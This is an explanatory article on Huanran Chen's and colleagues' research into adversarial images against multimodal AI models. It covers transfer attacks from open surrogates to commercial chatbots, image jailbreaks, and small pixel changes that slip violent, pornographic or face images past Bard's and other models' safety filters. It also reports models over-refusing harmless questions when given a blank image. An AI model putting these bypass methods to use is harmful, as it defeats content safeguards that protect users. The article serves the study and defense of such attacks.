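# Huanran Chen's research on the adversarial safety of multimodal models

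## Chen's view of adversarial examples, and why images add an attack surface

Huanran Chen is a machine learning researcher in Jun Zhu's group at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Chen studies adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly and deliberately changed so that an AI model gets them wrong. Most are images. The models range from simple image classifiers to multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, such as the one behind Google's Bard chatbot.

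Chen's papers lead to three conclusions. Letting a language model take images adds an attack surface, which is another place where it can be attacked. Attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones. The defenses, whether they use diffusion models (generative models that learn to remove noise from data) or mathematically prove resistance to small changes, protect only in part and require a lot of computation.

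Nearly all of this work is joint, and Chen didn't lead every project. Chen is first author of the papers that turn diffusion models into classifiers, and of one on combining several open models in an attack. Yinpeng Dong, one of Chen's advisors, is first author of the Bard study, and Chen is second. Chuan Liu and Chen are co-first authors of a later paper on scaling up such combinations. Chen is eighth of 13 authors on MultiTrust, a large benchmark for multimodal models.

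On an undated homepage, Chen writes that most AI researchers now treat a problem as a mapping from input to output, train a neural network on it end to end, and scale up. Chen wants academics to find out whether this approach has faults that scale won't fix. The first candidate is that "adversarial examples still pose significant risks in large models." Chen presents this as something to investigate, and the homepage has no measurements of how vulnerability changes with scale. Chen also wants alternatives ready in case the current approach stalls, and counts the diffusion-based defenses among them.

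### How the attacks work

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. If an attacker may change each number by at most 8, a pixel of (120, 64, 200) can become (128, 56, 208), a change few people would notice. This limit is called the perturbation budget, here 8/255. It is an ℓ∞ budget because it caps the largest change to any one number. An ℓ2 budget caps the total Euclidean change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is about 13.9 for this pixel. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) used an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*

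Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. A 224-by-224-pixel color image contains 150,528 numbers. A toy model might rescale each number to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by a weight of plus or minus 0.001, and add up the results to get a score. Random noise of size 8/255 mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 0.01. But if an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the changes add up and the score moves by 4.7. Real networks are far more complicated, but they respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the attack to work.

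The attacker needs the model's weights to choose those directions exactly. An attack that uses the weights is called white-box, and one made without them is called black-box. In a transfer attack, a black-box attacker prepares the picture on an open model, called a surrogate, and hopes that it also fools the closed target. Defenders can use adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them, but Dong and colleagues think this takes too much computing and reduces accuracy too much for very large models.

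*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of a multimodal model, which has a few more parts than a classifier. A vision encoder, often a version of OpenAI's CLIP, turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller connecting network converts the embedding into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the result along with the user's text. In MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two popular open models of 2023, the developers left the encoder unchanged and trained other parts of the model.

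### The argument in the Bard study

Dong and colleagues base their argument on the weaknesses of a multimodal model's components. Vision models are still easy to fool after years of research. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny pictures, where the best accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255 rose only from 65.88% in October 2020 to 70.69% in August 2023.

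Multimodal models inherit this problem from their image encoders. If slight changes to a few pixels distort the embedding, the language model receives the wrong embedding, no matter how well it handles text.

Images are also easier to attack than text because they are close to continuous. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, calculate whether that helped, and repeat. Text doesn't allow such small changes, since there is nothing halfway between the words "castle" and "cat." Images are also high-dimensional. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 224-by-224 picture in MiniGPT-4 takes up 32 tokens, the word-sized units a language model reads, and that there are about 10^362,507 such pictures. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 32 tokens of text allow 10^128 combinations. Continuity matters more than this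 difference in number, because 10^128 texts are already far more than anyone could try, whereas continuity lets the attacker calculate where to look.

For these reasons, Dong and colleagues expect adversarial images to be harder to defend against than adversarial text, though they ran no text attacks for comparison. Other researchers ran such attacks in white-box studies of open models, which first appeared in 2023. Carlini and colleagues got every multimodal model they attacked to produce toxic text, while the text attacks available then mostly failed against a language model with safety training. Qi and colleagues found that a single altered image could make a model comply with a wide range of harmful instructions. Their text attack took about 12 times as much computation and was less effective. Bailey and colleagues used images to control LLaVA in four ways, including making it leak a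 user's private text and repeat a false claim, and each kind of attack worked more than 80% of the time.

The gap between images and text may not last. Carlini and colleagues tested the text attacks on puzzles that they knew had solutions, and the better attack still missed nearly 90% of them, which suggests that the attacks were weak rather than that the models were strong. They conjectured that better text attacks would succeed, and Qi and colleagues also warned that the gap might narrow. Chen's later work with co-authors fits the conjecture. By Chen's account, existing text defenses had 0% robustness against white-box attacks. Images give an attacker another way in, but text may be just as vulnerable to an attacker who has the model's weights.

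### Wrong descriptions and broken safety rules

An adversarial image can make a model describe a picture wrongly or do something that its safety training should have prevented. People often confuse these two harms. The Bard study mostly measured wrong descriptions. Dong and colleagues asked the chatbot to describe a picture and counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, such as by mistaking a panda's face for a woman's. The attack succeeded on 22 of 100 images. They call the task "not very harmful in some sense," and they left black-box attacks on the safety training of commercial models for future work.

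The attacker's position differs too. Someone who wants a chatbot to break its rules may well be the user, who has no need to hide the changes to the picture. Qi and colleagues point out that when a defense assumes a small limit on the changes, such a user can exceed it. A third party who plants a picture on a web page for someone else's AI assistant to read has more reason to keep the changes invisible.

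Misreading an image is more serious in a safety filter than in a description of an ostrich, because the error can let through images the filter was meant to block. Bard had filters that rejected faces and violent or pornographic images, and Dong and colleagues got some of these images past the filters with small pixel changes.

### The same question, with and without a picture

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers both harms. The team tested 21 multimodal models, four of them proprietary, on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. For the tasks that don't need a picture, they asked a question in text alone, then repeated it with a relevant or irrelevant picture to see whether the answer changed.

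One such task tests whether a model will reveal personal details from earlier in a conversation. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, refused 51% of the time with only text, about 26% with an irrelevant picture, and 1.5% with a relevant one. A version of MiniGPT-4 built on Meta's Llama 2 language model refused 100%, 67% and 24% of the time in the same three conditions. Nobody had tampered with the pictures. The team picked these two models as examples, however, and the overall pattern was less consistent. In other text tasks, irrelevant pictures sometimes shifted the results in no consistent direction, and relevant ones sometimes helped models get facts right.

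Tampering had a larger effect on descriptions. When captioning simple objects, most models were right more than 90% of the time on clean pictures but less than 20% on adversarial ones. Two models, CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, were much more robust. Both use unusually large encoders that differ from the common ones, which is consistent with the weakness coming from the encoder. Zhang and colleagues add that this protection can disappear once attackers include those encoders among their surrogates.

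The language model's training also affected how well the models followed safety rules. The Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 start from the same language model, but the developers of mPLUG-Owl2 trained it further on multimodal data. When the team typed harmful requests into an image, the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time on MiniGPT-4 and 34.5% of the time on mPLUG-Owl2. Some of the apparent vulnerability to images may therefore come from later training that weakened the effects of safety training.

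The same team, again with Chen, extended the benchmark to 30 models in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). This isn't an independent check, but it includes a useful test of remedies, in which fixing one weakness did little for the other. LLaVA-1.5 initially scored 28 out of 100 for adversarial robustness and 37 for resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around its safety rules. Replacing its encoder with an adversarially trained one raised the robustness score to 75 but the jailbreak score only to 45. Training the original model on examples of refusals raised the jailbreak score to 98 but the robustness score only to 34.

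The benchmark is also somewhat relevant to Chen's doubts about scale. More capable models tended to be more trustworthy, with a correlation of 0.60 between general ability and trustworthiness across the first 21 models and 0.69 across the larger set. But the best performers, GPT-4V and Claude 3, had also received more safety work than most open models, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

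### Newer models

Pixel attacks still work on open models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and Meta's later Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about pictures, and both models lost accuracy. Llama scored lower on clean pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, so better clean performance didn't bring better resistance. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) found that models without robust training scored near zero under attack. Whether an encoder's robustness carried over to the full model depended on large-scale adversarial training with both images and text, and scaling up image-only training wasn't enough. This finding comes closer to directly supporting Chen's view than anything on the homepage.

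The evidence on safety rules is more mixed and comes from ordinary pictures without optimized pixel changes. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 samples, each with a text version and a version that combined text with an image. Four open models refused the unsafe requests about 32 percentage points less often when an image was involved. The drop was 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the team had those two closed models compare the versions, both judged at least 97% of the unsafe pairs to have the same intent, which suggests that the image versions were not just vaguer.

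The team also examined the open models' internal representations. Unsafe text requests fell in a region that triggers refusal, while most unsafe requests with images fell outside it. When the researchers shifted the representations of image requests into that region, the models refused even harmless requests. This showed that the models could still refuse, but the images bypassed that ability. Further training to move unsafe image requests back into the region raised the average refusal rate to 99%, with less than a 2% loss in general performance. The weakness therefore seems repairable without a new kind of model, at least for ordinary images.

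Other tests found little or no drop in refusals when images were involved. *MUSE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% of harmful requests as text and 96% as images, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93% to 96%. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), five of ten models refused more than 90% of direct harmful requests regardless of the accompanying picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 91% to 77% with a harmful picture, while adding any picture made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more often. The choice of requests probably explains part of the disagreement. A model can refuse based on the text alone if the text states the harm, but it has to combine the text and the picture when the picture carries some of the meaning, as in many of the *MMAligner* samples.

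An image can also make a model too cautious. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white image to harmless questions on sensitive-sounding topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 12% to 46%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed. On harmful requests, the blank image lowered the rate of harmful answers by 5 to 18 percentage points. Three open models did not refuse harmless questions more often with the image, but another, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused them about 30 percentage points more often. It had no outside filter in place, so the developer's moderation software can't fully explain the effect.

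## Attacks carried from open models to commercial chatbots

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, use an analogy with machine learning to explain why a picture prepared on open surrogate models can also fool a closed model. In this analogy, the surrogates are the training data and the closed model is the test data. A network trained on a handful of photographs may memorize them and fail on new ones. Similarly, a picture altered to fool one open model may exploit that model's quirks and fail on others.

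### Why some altered images transfer

Ideally, the attacker would choose the altered picture x that solves

minimize E[L(f(x), y)], subject to ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, y is its correct label, and ε is the perturbation budget. The loss L gets smaller as the output of the model f moves further from y, and E is the average over all the models the attacker might face. Nobody can compute that average, so the attacker averages over a few surrogates and hopes the result also works on the others.

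For each surrogate there is a nearby picture p at which the attack on that model works best. Around p the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, and moving from p to x raises it by ½(x − p)ᵀH(x − p). The matrix H, called the Hessian, records how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Chen and colleagues leave aside the height of the bottom of the bowl, citing earlier findings that such low points are about equally good in neural networks. They then bound the rest:

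E[(x − p)ᵀH(x − p)] ≤ E[‖H‖] · E[‖x − p‖²]

The first factor is the average sharpness of the bowls, and the second is the average squared distance from their lowest points. Halving the sharpness halves the bound, and halving every distance cuts it to a quarter. An altered picture should therefore transfer better if it lies close to every surrogate's optimum and the loss around it is flat. Chen and colleagues call such a picture a common weakness. Their attack searches for flat regions and favors changes on which the surrogates agree.

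The bound depends on the assumption that sharpness and distance are uncorrelated across models. Suppose one model has a sharpness of 4 and a squared distance of 4, and another has 1 and 1. In one dimension, the left side is (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5 and the right side is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so the bound fails. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable because sharpness describes a bowl's shape and distance describes its position. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Fan and colleagues suggesting that flatness alone doesn't determine how well an attack transfers.

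The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound. Chen and colleagues tested their method on 31 image classifiers. Against the best-defended ones, it beat a standard ensemble attack by about 30 percentage points. Seeking agreement among the surrogates helped most when one of them resembled the target.

### What happened with Bard

Dong, Chen and their co-authors tried this attack on commercial chatbots in September 2023. They altered their 100 pictures, within the 16/255 budget, to push the pictures' embeddings in three open encoders as far as possible from those of the originals. Bard misdescribed 22 of the altered pictures, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86. In October, GPT-4V misdescribed 45. Bing Chat rejected another 30 because it detected noise, so it misdescribed 37% of those it accepted. Without an attack, none of the four chatbots misdescribed more than four pictures.

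With only 100 pictures, a 22% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 31%. Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four, but the sample is too small to show that it is more robust than Bing Chat. Their comparison of surrogates is weaker because it used only 20 pictures, so each picture changes the success rate by five percentage points. Single encoders fooled Bard on at most one picture, pairs on two or three, and all three together on four, a trend that fits the theory.

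The result also depended on how the team ran the attack. In an earlier test with the same three encoders and budget, Chen and colleagues got Bard to misdescribe only 12 of 100 pictures. The later study used many more optimization steps, which may explain the improvement.

Dong and colleagues also attacked whole open multimodal models, including their language models, to make them produce a chosen false description. These attacks fooled Bard only 10% of the time. The researchers suggest that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, which would make an attack on the encoder alone more likely to work on other models.

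The team got 4 to 8% of face pictures past Bard's face filter at 16/255 and 7 to 38% at 32/255, depending on the dataset. It also got 36% of violent, bloody or pornographic pictures past Bard's toxicity filter. The paper records no response from Google or the other companies.

### Does adding surrogates keep helping?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a paper they later revised, tested how much an attacker gains from more surrogates. They mostly ran targeted attacks, which must make a model see a particular object, such as a cat, rather than just any wrong one. Using up to 64 open image classifiers as surrogates and seven others as targets, they found that

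attack success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target model and the set-up. Each doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 gains no more than going from one to two. The rule must also break down before the rate reaches 100%. When Liu and colleagues accepted any wrong answer, they had to cut the budget to 2/255 to keep the attack from hitting that ceiling.

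The gains also depended on the algorithm. As the number of surrogates grew, the pixel changes that worked best against each one conflicted more, and simple averaging almost canceled them out. The common-weakness attack avoided this problem.

To attack commercial chatbots, the team used 12 open versions of CLIP as surrogates. In the abstract, the team reports a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o, but the detailed results only partly support this. At 16/255, the rates were 99% for cats, 52% for cars, 91% for ships, 89% for deer and 97% for birds, a mean of about 86%. At 8/255, the mean was about 47%. In the introduction, the team also reports rates above 80% on the other commercial models, but the means at 16/255 were 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

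These figures come from the looser of two metrics, in which a GPT model is used to check whether the chatbot's description mentions the target object. A description of a street with a cat in it could therefore count as a success even if the street was the original subject. The stricter metric also requires that the altered picture not look badly corrupted. Under that metric, the attack succeeded more than 30% of the time for most target objects at 8/255.

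Neither metric is comparable with the one in the Bard study. If an attack was meant to make a chatbot mistake a panda for a cat, but the chatbot saw a woman, Dong and colleagues would count a success and Liu and colleagues a failure. If the chatbot described a panda beside a cat, Dong and colleagues could count a failure and Liu and colleagues a success. Liu and colleagues claim a success rate 40% higher than the Bard study's, although the two studies used different definitions of success, different chatbots and different numbers of surrogate models.

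The results at 16/255 have another problem. Liu and colleagues write that at this budget or above, the original picture's influence disappears and the attack becomes a form of image generation. If the attack has in effect drawn a cat, a chatbot that mentions a cat isn't entirely wrong, so the 8/255 results are better evidence of hidden manipulation.

On the homepage, Chen credits the Bard paper with success rates above 50% on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. The paper reports 45% on GPT-4V and includes no tests of Claude or Gemini. It reports 22% on Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. The scaling study tested newer models from all three families, and its results come closer to Chen's claim, at least at 16/255.

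The scaling paper gets its logarithmic rule by fitting a curve to data. It also contains a theorem that the gap between the attacker's loss and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T if the surrogates are independent random draws from one population of models. Real classifiers don't meet this condition, since developers train many of them on the same ImageNet pictures. Liu and colleagues admit this and call the theorem only "a sign of convergence," not directly related to their measurements.

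Yao and colleagues offer a theory that doesn't require independent surrogates. They measure how far an altered picture falls short of the most transferable picture within the budget. For one common loss function, this shortfall shrinks when the picture does more damage to the models' average prediction or when the models disagree more about it. A separate upper bound on the shortfall tightens when there are more surrogates and when they depend less on each other. The advice to use varied surrogates is compatible with Chen's common weakness, because the attacker can choose very different models and then look for a picture that fools them all.

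Their experiments support adding surrogate models, but they tested small networks on simple images, not chatbots. Disagreement among the models contributed little directly, often a tenth or a hundredth as much as the damage to the average prediction.

### Current commercial models

Companies have replaced Bard, GPT-4V and GPT-4o several times, so the percentages reported for them don't describe today's chatbots. But later research shows that transfer attacks still work.

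Jia, Qin and colleagues tested an attack on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6 in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (August 2026). Using 1,000 pairs of pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255, they altered one picture in each pair to make the models describe it as the other. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o rated the similarity between a model's descriptions of the altered and target pictures at least 0.5 out of 1. The attack succeeded 56 to 61% of the time on the GPT models, 76% on Claude and 81% on Gemini, for a mean of 67%.

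Older attacks succeeded less often than the new one. M-Attack, from 2025, averaged 35% on six slightly earlier commercial models, compared with 75% for the new attack. Two other attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on GPT-5.5 but only 25 to 32% on the GPT-5.6 models. Their success rates fell much less on the newer Claude models and rose slightly on the newer Gemini. OpenAI's newer models may therefore be harder to fool with an existing attack, but the new attack made up much of the drop.

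Other comparisons between model generations are mixed too. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted attack better than small GPT-4.1 models when judging whether a picture matched a text. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), however, attacks succeeded more often on the newer Claude 4.7 (77%) than on Claude 4.6 (69%).

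Attack success still depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a mean success rate of 77% on ten commercial models at 16/255. On six of them, the mean was 48% at 8/255, 67% at 12/255 and 81% at 16/255. More reasoning didn't reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

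Nie and colleagues reached 81% with only three open encoders, and adding a fourth raised the rate by less than a percentage point. Liu and colleagues had urged researchers to run larger experiments rather than design complex algorithms for a few surrogates. The logarithmic rule may still hold for a given attack, but recent progress has come largely from better algorithms.

These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results with a similarity threshold of 0.9, at which its best attack succeeded only 3 to 15% of the time on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini models. Current attacks often make a chatbot get the general subject of a picture wrong, but they seldom make it describe the altered picture almost exactly as it would describe the target.

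An attack is also much harder when it must produce a particular wrong answer. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), M-Attack succeeded 14% of the time on average across four open models when it had to produce a chosen subject, and 43% when it only had to change the answer. The targeted rate on one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was 3.5%. Jia and colleagues got 57% with M-Attack on the same model, but they used different pictures and their own choice of surrogates, so a single success rate is hard to interpret without those details.

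### Images that break safety rules

Attacks that make a chatbot misdescribe a picture transfer more easily between models than attacks that make it obey a harmful request. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images to make open models answer harmful requests, and evaluated more than 40 models. The images always worked on the models they were optimized against, even when a single image was optimized against eight at once. They almost never worked on any other model, including models that shared a vision encoder or language model with the ones attacked.

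The image attacks transferred only between very closely related models. When the team made an image to attack one model and tried it on versions trained from the same starting point with extra data, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Attacking eight closely related models at once produced nearly the maximum score on most of the targets, but an outsider rarely has eight near-copies of a commercial chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they don't claim transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

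*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites a second team, Rando and colleagues, that independently failed to get image jailbreaks to transfer. To explain the failure, the paper considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent information differently inside. Changing the input affects both networks equally. But if an attacker finds a harmful change to the first network's internal numbers and copies it into the second, the change may point in an unrelated direction.

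If the two representations differ by a random rotation, the copied change is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it. Its average strength, ignoring direction, is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for smaller language models, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model more like a change to its internal representations than like ordinary input, because the model receives it as an embedding. In their tests, text jailbreaks, which are ordinary input, transferred to some new multimodal models up to 100% of the time but never to others. Image jailbreaks also transferred when the models' internal representations were similar enough.

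This explanation fits the Bard study, where attacking only the encoders worked better than attacking whole multimodal models. To get a wrong description, an attacker mainly has to change what the picture seems to show, while a jailbreak also requires steering a particular language model.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, agree that earlier image jailbreaks transferred poorly, but report one that transfers well across models and harmful requests. The failures of 2024 were therefore at least partly due to the attacks available then.

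An attacker may not need a jailbreak if the chatbot is used to screen pictures. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, or sexual or shocking content. On unsafe pictures, their attack cut the average detection rate from 76% to 9% for GPT-5.5 and from 66% to 1% for Claude. The models sometimes described violent scenes as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen.

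## Diffusion models as a defense

At the end of the Bard study, Dong and colleagues call adversarial training arguably the most effective defense, but say that it lowers accuracy and often takes about ten times as long as standard training. It also protects poorly against types of perturbation not used in training, so a model that resists ℓ∞ perturbations may still fail against ℓ2 ones. They prefer purification, which aims to remove perturbations from an image before the model processes it, because developers could put a purifier in front of any model without retraining it.

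### Adversarial training of multimodal models

Later research suggests that the loss of accuracy can be small. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the image encoder. For each training picture, the model writes one description of the clean version and one of an attacked version. Training then favors the first description over the second, and teaches the model to give the first when it sees the attacked picture. To save computation, Liu, Gui and colleagues trained the encoder with a language model of 450 million parameters, then moved the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is about 15 times as large.

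With the new encoder, LLaVA's CIDEr score on clean pictures barely changed, from 115.5 to 115.3. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those written by people. Under a white-box attack at 4/255, the score fell by more than half, to 47.6, compared with 3.1 for the original encoder and 32.6 for the best earlier method. The team also tried to force the model to produce five chosen false captions, on 20 pictures each. This worked every time with the original encoder but never with the new one.

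Malik and two co-authors tested AdPO with a stronger attack, which uses several correct answers to find weak points and then attacks the surviving pictures again. AdPO did better than FARE, an earlier method that also retrains only the encoder, but both remained weak. According to Malik, these methods keep the new embeddings close to CLIP's so that the encoder still fits existing models, which limits how robust it can become.

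Malik's team instead took an encoder that other researchers had adversarially trained on a huge set of web images and captions, and trained LLaVA around it. In another version, they also adversarially trained the connecting network and the language model. The table gives average caption scores on two datasets and average accuracy on four sets of questions about images, with the stronger attack at 8/255.

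| Version of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Standard encoder, rest adversarially trained | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE encoder | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-trained robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Web-trained robust encoder, rest adversarially trained | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

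Most of the gain came from the encoder. Adversarially training the rest of the model helped a little if the encoder was already robust but ruined the model if it wasn't.

These results also weaken the objection about computing. Training the encoder takes the most compute, but its weights are public, so a developer can reuse them. The last stage used three attack steps per picture, so that stage alone needed roughly four passes through the model instead of one. However, none of these studies trained a model close to the size of a leading commercial one. The objection about other kinds of change also remains, because Malik's team varied the attack algorithm but kept the same sort of limit on pixel changes.

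### DiffPure and the attacks on it

DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known purifier based on a diffusion model. To train a diffusion model, developers mix each picture x with random noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x + σ_t · ε

As the noise level t rises, the picture's share α_t shrinks relative to the noise, and the network learns to predict ε from the mixture. It can then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise a little at a time. DiffPure starts from the attacked picture instead. It adds enough noise to mask the attacker's changes, removes the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

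Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the picture's details. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 fairly similar classes, a classifier protected by DiffPure got only 39% of clean pictures right.

DiffPure's developers reported 71.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack that could change each pixel by at most 8/255. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) reduced this to 44.53%. An attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the answer through about 100 denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory, and the result varies between runs because the noise is random. The original evaluation approximated this calculation. Chen and colleagues calculated the exact gradients, the directions in which to change each pixel, and averaged them over ten runs at each of 200 attack steps. By their own measurements,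 about 640 runs were needed, so an attack that averaged more runs might lower the accuracy further. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 reduced accuracy less, from 80.60% to 75.59%.

An attacker doesn't need access to DiffPure to get past it. In the earlier paper on combining surrogates, Chen and colleagues used a transfer attack to fool a classifier protected by DiffPure 97.5% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the CIFAR-10 result because they used larger, ImageNet-type images and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

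The 2024 paper attributes the defense's weakness to the classifier behind the purifier. The attacks couldn't make the diffusion model turn a picture into one of another class, but some of the attacker's changes remained after purification, and they were enough to fool an ordinary classifier. When the team kept DiffPure but replaced the ordinary classifier with one built from a diffusion model, accuracy under attack rose from 53.52% to 69.92%, which supports this explanation. (The 53.52% baseline is higher than DiffPure's accuracy in the main test.) But replacing DiffPure with the team's own purifier also helped, raising an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 71.68%, so the classifier can't be the only weak part.

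### Turning a diffusion model into a classifier

The Robust Diffusion Classifier replaces an ordinary classifier with diffusion models that take a label as well as a noisy picture. If the picture shows a cat, the model should predict the noise better when given the label "cat" than when given "truck."

Bayes' theorem turns this idea into probabilities. For a picture x and a label y,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

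If all labels are equally common, the most probable label is the one under which the picture itself is most likely. A diffusion model can't calculate that likelihood exactly, but its prediction error gives a lower bound:

log p(x | y) ≥ −e_y + C, where e_y = E[w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²]

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, w_t is a weight for each noise level, and C is a small constant. The error e_y is an average over noise levels and random noise. Chen and colleagues treat the bound as if it were exact, which gives

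p(y | x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_k exp(−e_k)

This formula, known as a softmax, turns the errors into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the errors for a picture are 2 for "cat," 3 for "dog" and 5 for "truck." The exponentials of the negated errors are about 0.135, 0.050 and 0.007, so the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4% after rounding. If an attacker raises the cat error to 2.9 and lowers the dog error to 2.4, "dog" becomes the most likely label, at about 60%. Adding the same amount to all three errors would not change the probabilities. For the same reason, the gap between the bound and the true likelihood doesn't affect them if it is equal for every label, but an attacker may be able to make it unequal.

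Chen and colleagues worked out what an ideal diffusion model would do. For a given set of pictures, the model with the smallest possible error gives each label the score

−E[(α_t / σ_t²) ‖Σ_i s_i (x − x_i)‖²]

where the x_i are the pictures with that label, and the weights s_i add up to 1 and favor the pictures closest to the input. The classifier therefore picks the label whose pictures lie nearest. The team attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and it kept 100% accuracy. But the set included the test pictures, so the ideal model had in effect memorized the answers. The result shows that the approach can work in principle, and says little about new pictures. A real diffusion model managed only 35.94% at 8/255.

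To close some of this gap, the team added a purifier called likelihood maximization. It changes the picture in five small steps, by no more than 8/255 in total, to reduce the model's prediction error. Because the correct label is unknown, it uses the error computed without a label. The limit must be large enough to remove the attack but small enough not to turn the picture into one of another class. The purifier raised accuracy under attack from 35.94% to 80.07% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.55% to 88.18%.

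This version was slow because it has to predict the noise separately for every label. With K labels and T noise levels, classifying one picture takes K × T runs of the network. For CIFAR-10's ten labels, that took 9.86 seconds per picture on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card. At that speed, ImageNet's 1,000 labels would take more than 16 minutes. The team changed the network's last layer so that it predicts the noise for all the labels at once. This multi-head network needs only T runs, plus the five purification steps, and takes 1.43 seconds per picture, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained classifier.

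With the usual diffusion training, the new network was only 60% accurate, because its predictions for different labels were nearly identical. With standard classifier training, it was 82% accurate on clean pictures but 0% under attack, perhaps because it no longer had to learn to remove noise. Training it to copy the predictions of an existing diffusion model worked. Chen and colleagues write that the faster version kept its robustness, but in their results its accuracy under attack fell from 80.07% to 75.67%.

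### How robust is the classifier?

The paper's main result, 75.67%, is 4.77 percentage points above the best adversarially trained model, whose training also used images generated by a diffusion model. The team tested on only 512 CIFAR-10 images because the attacks required so much computation, so the lead amounts to about 24 images. The table also covers an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 and an attack that slightly warps the image.

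| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

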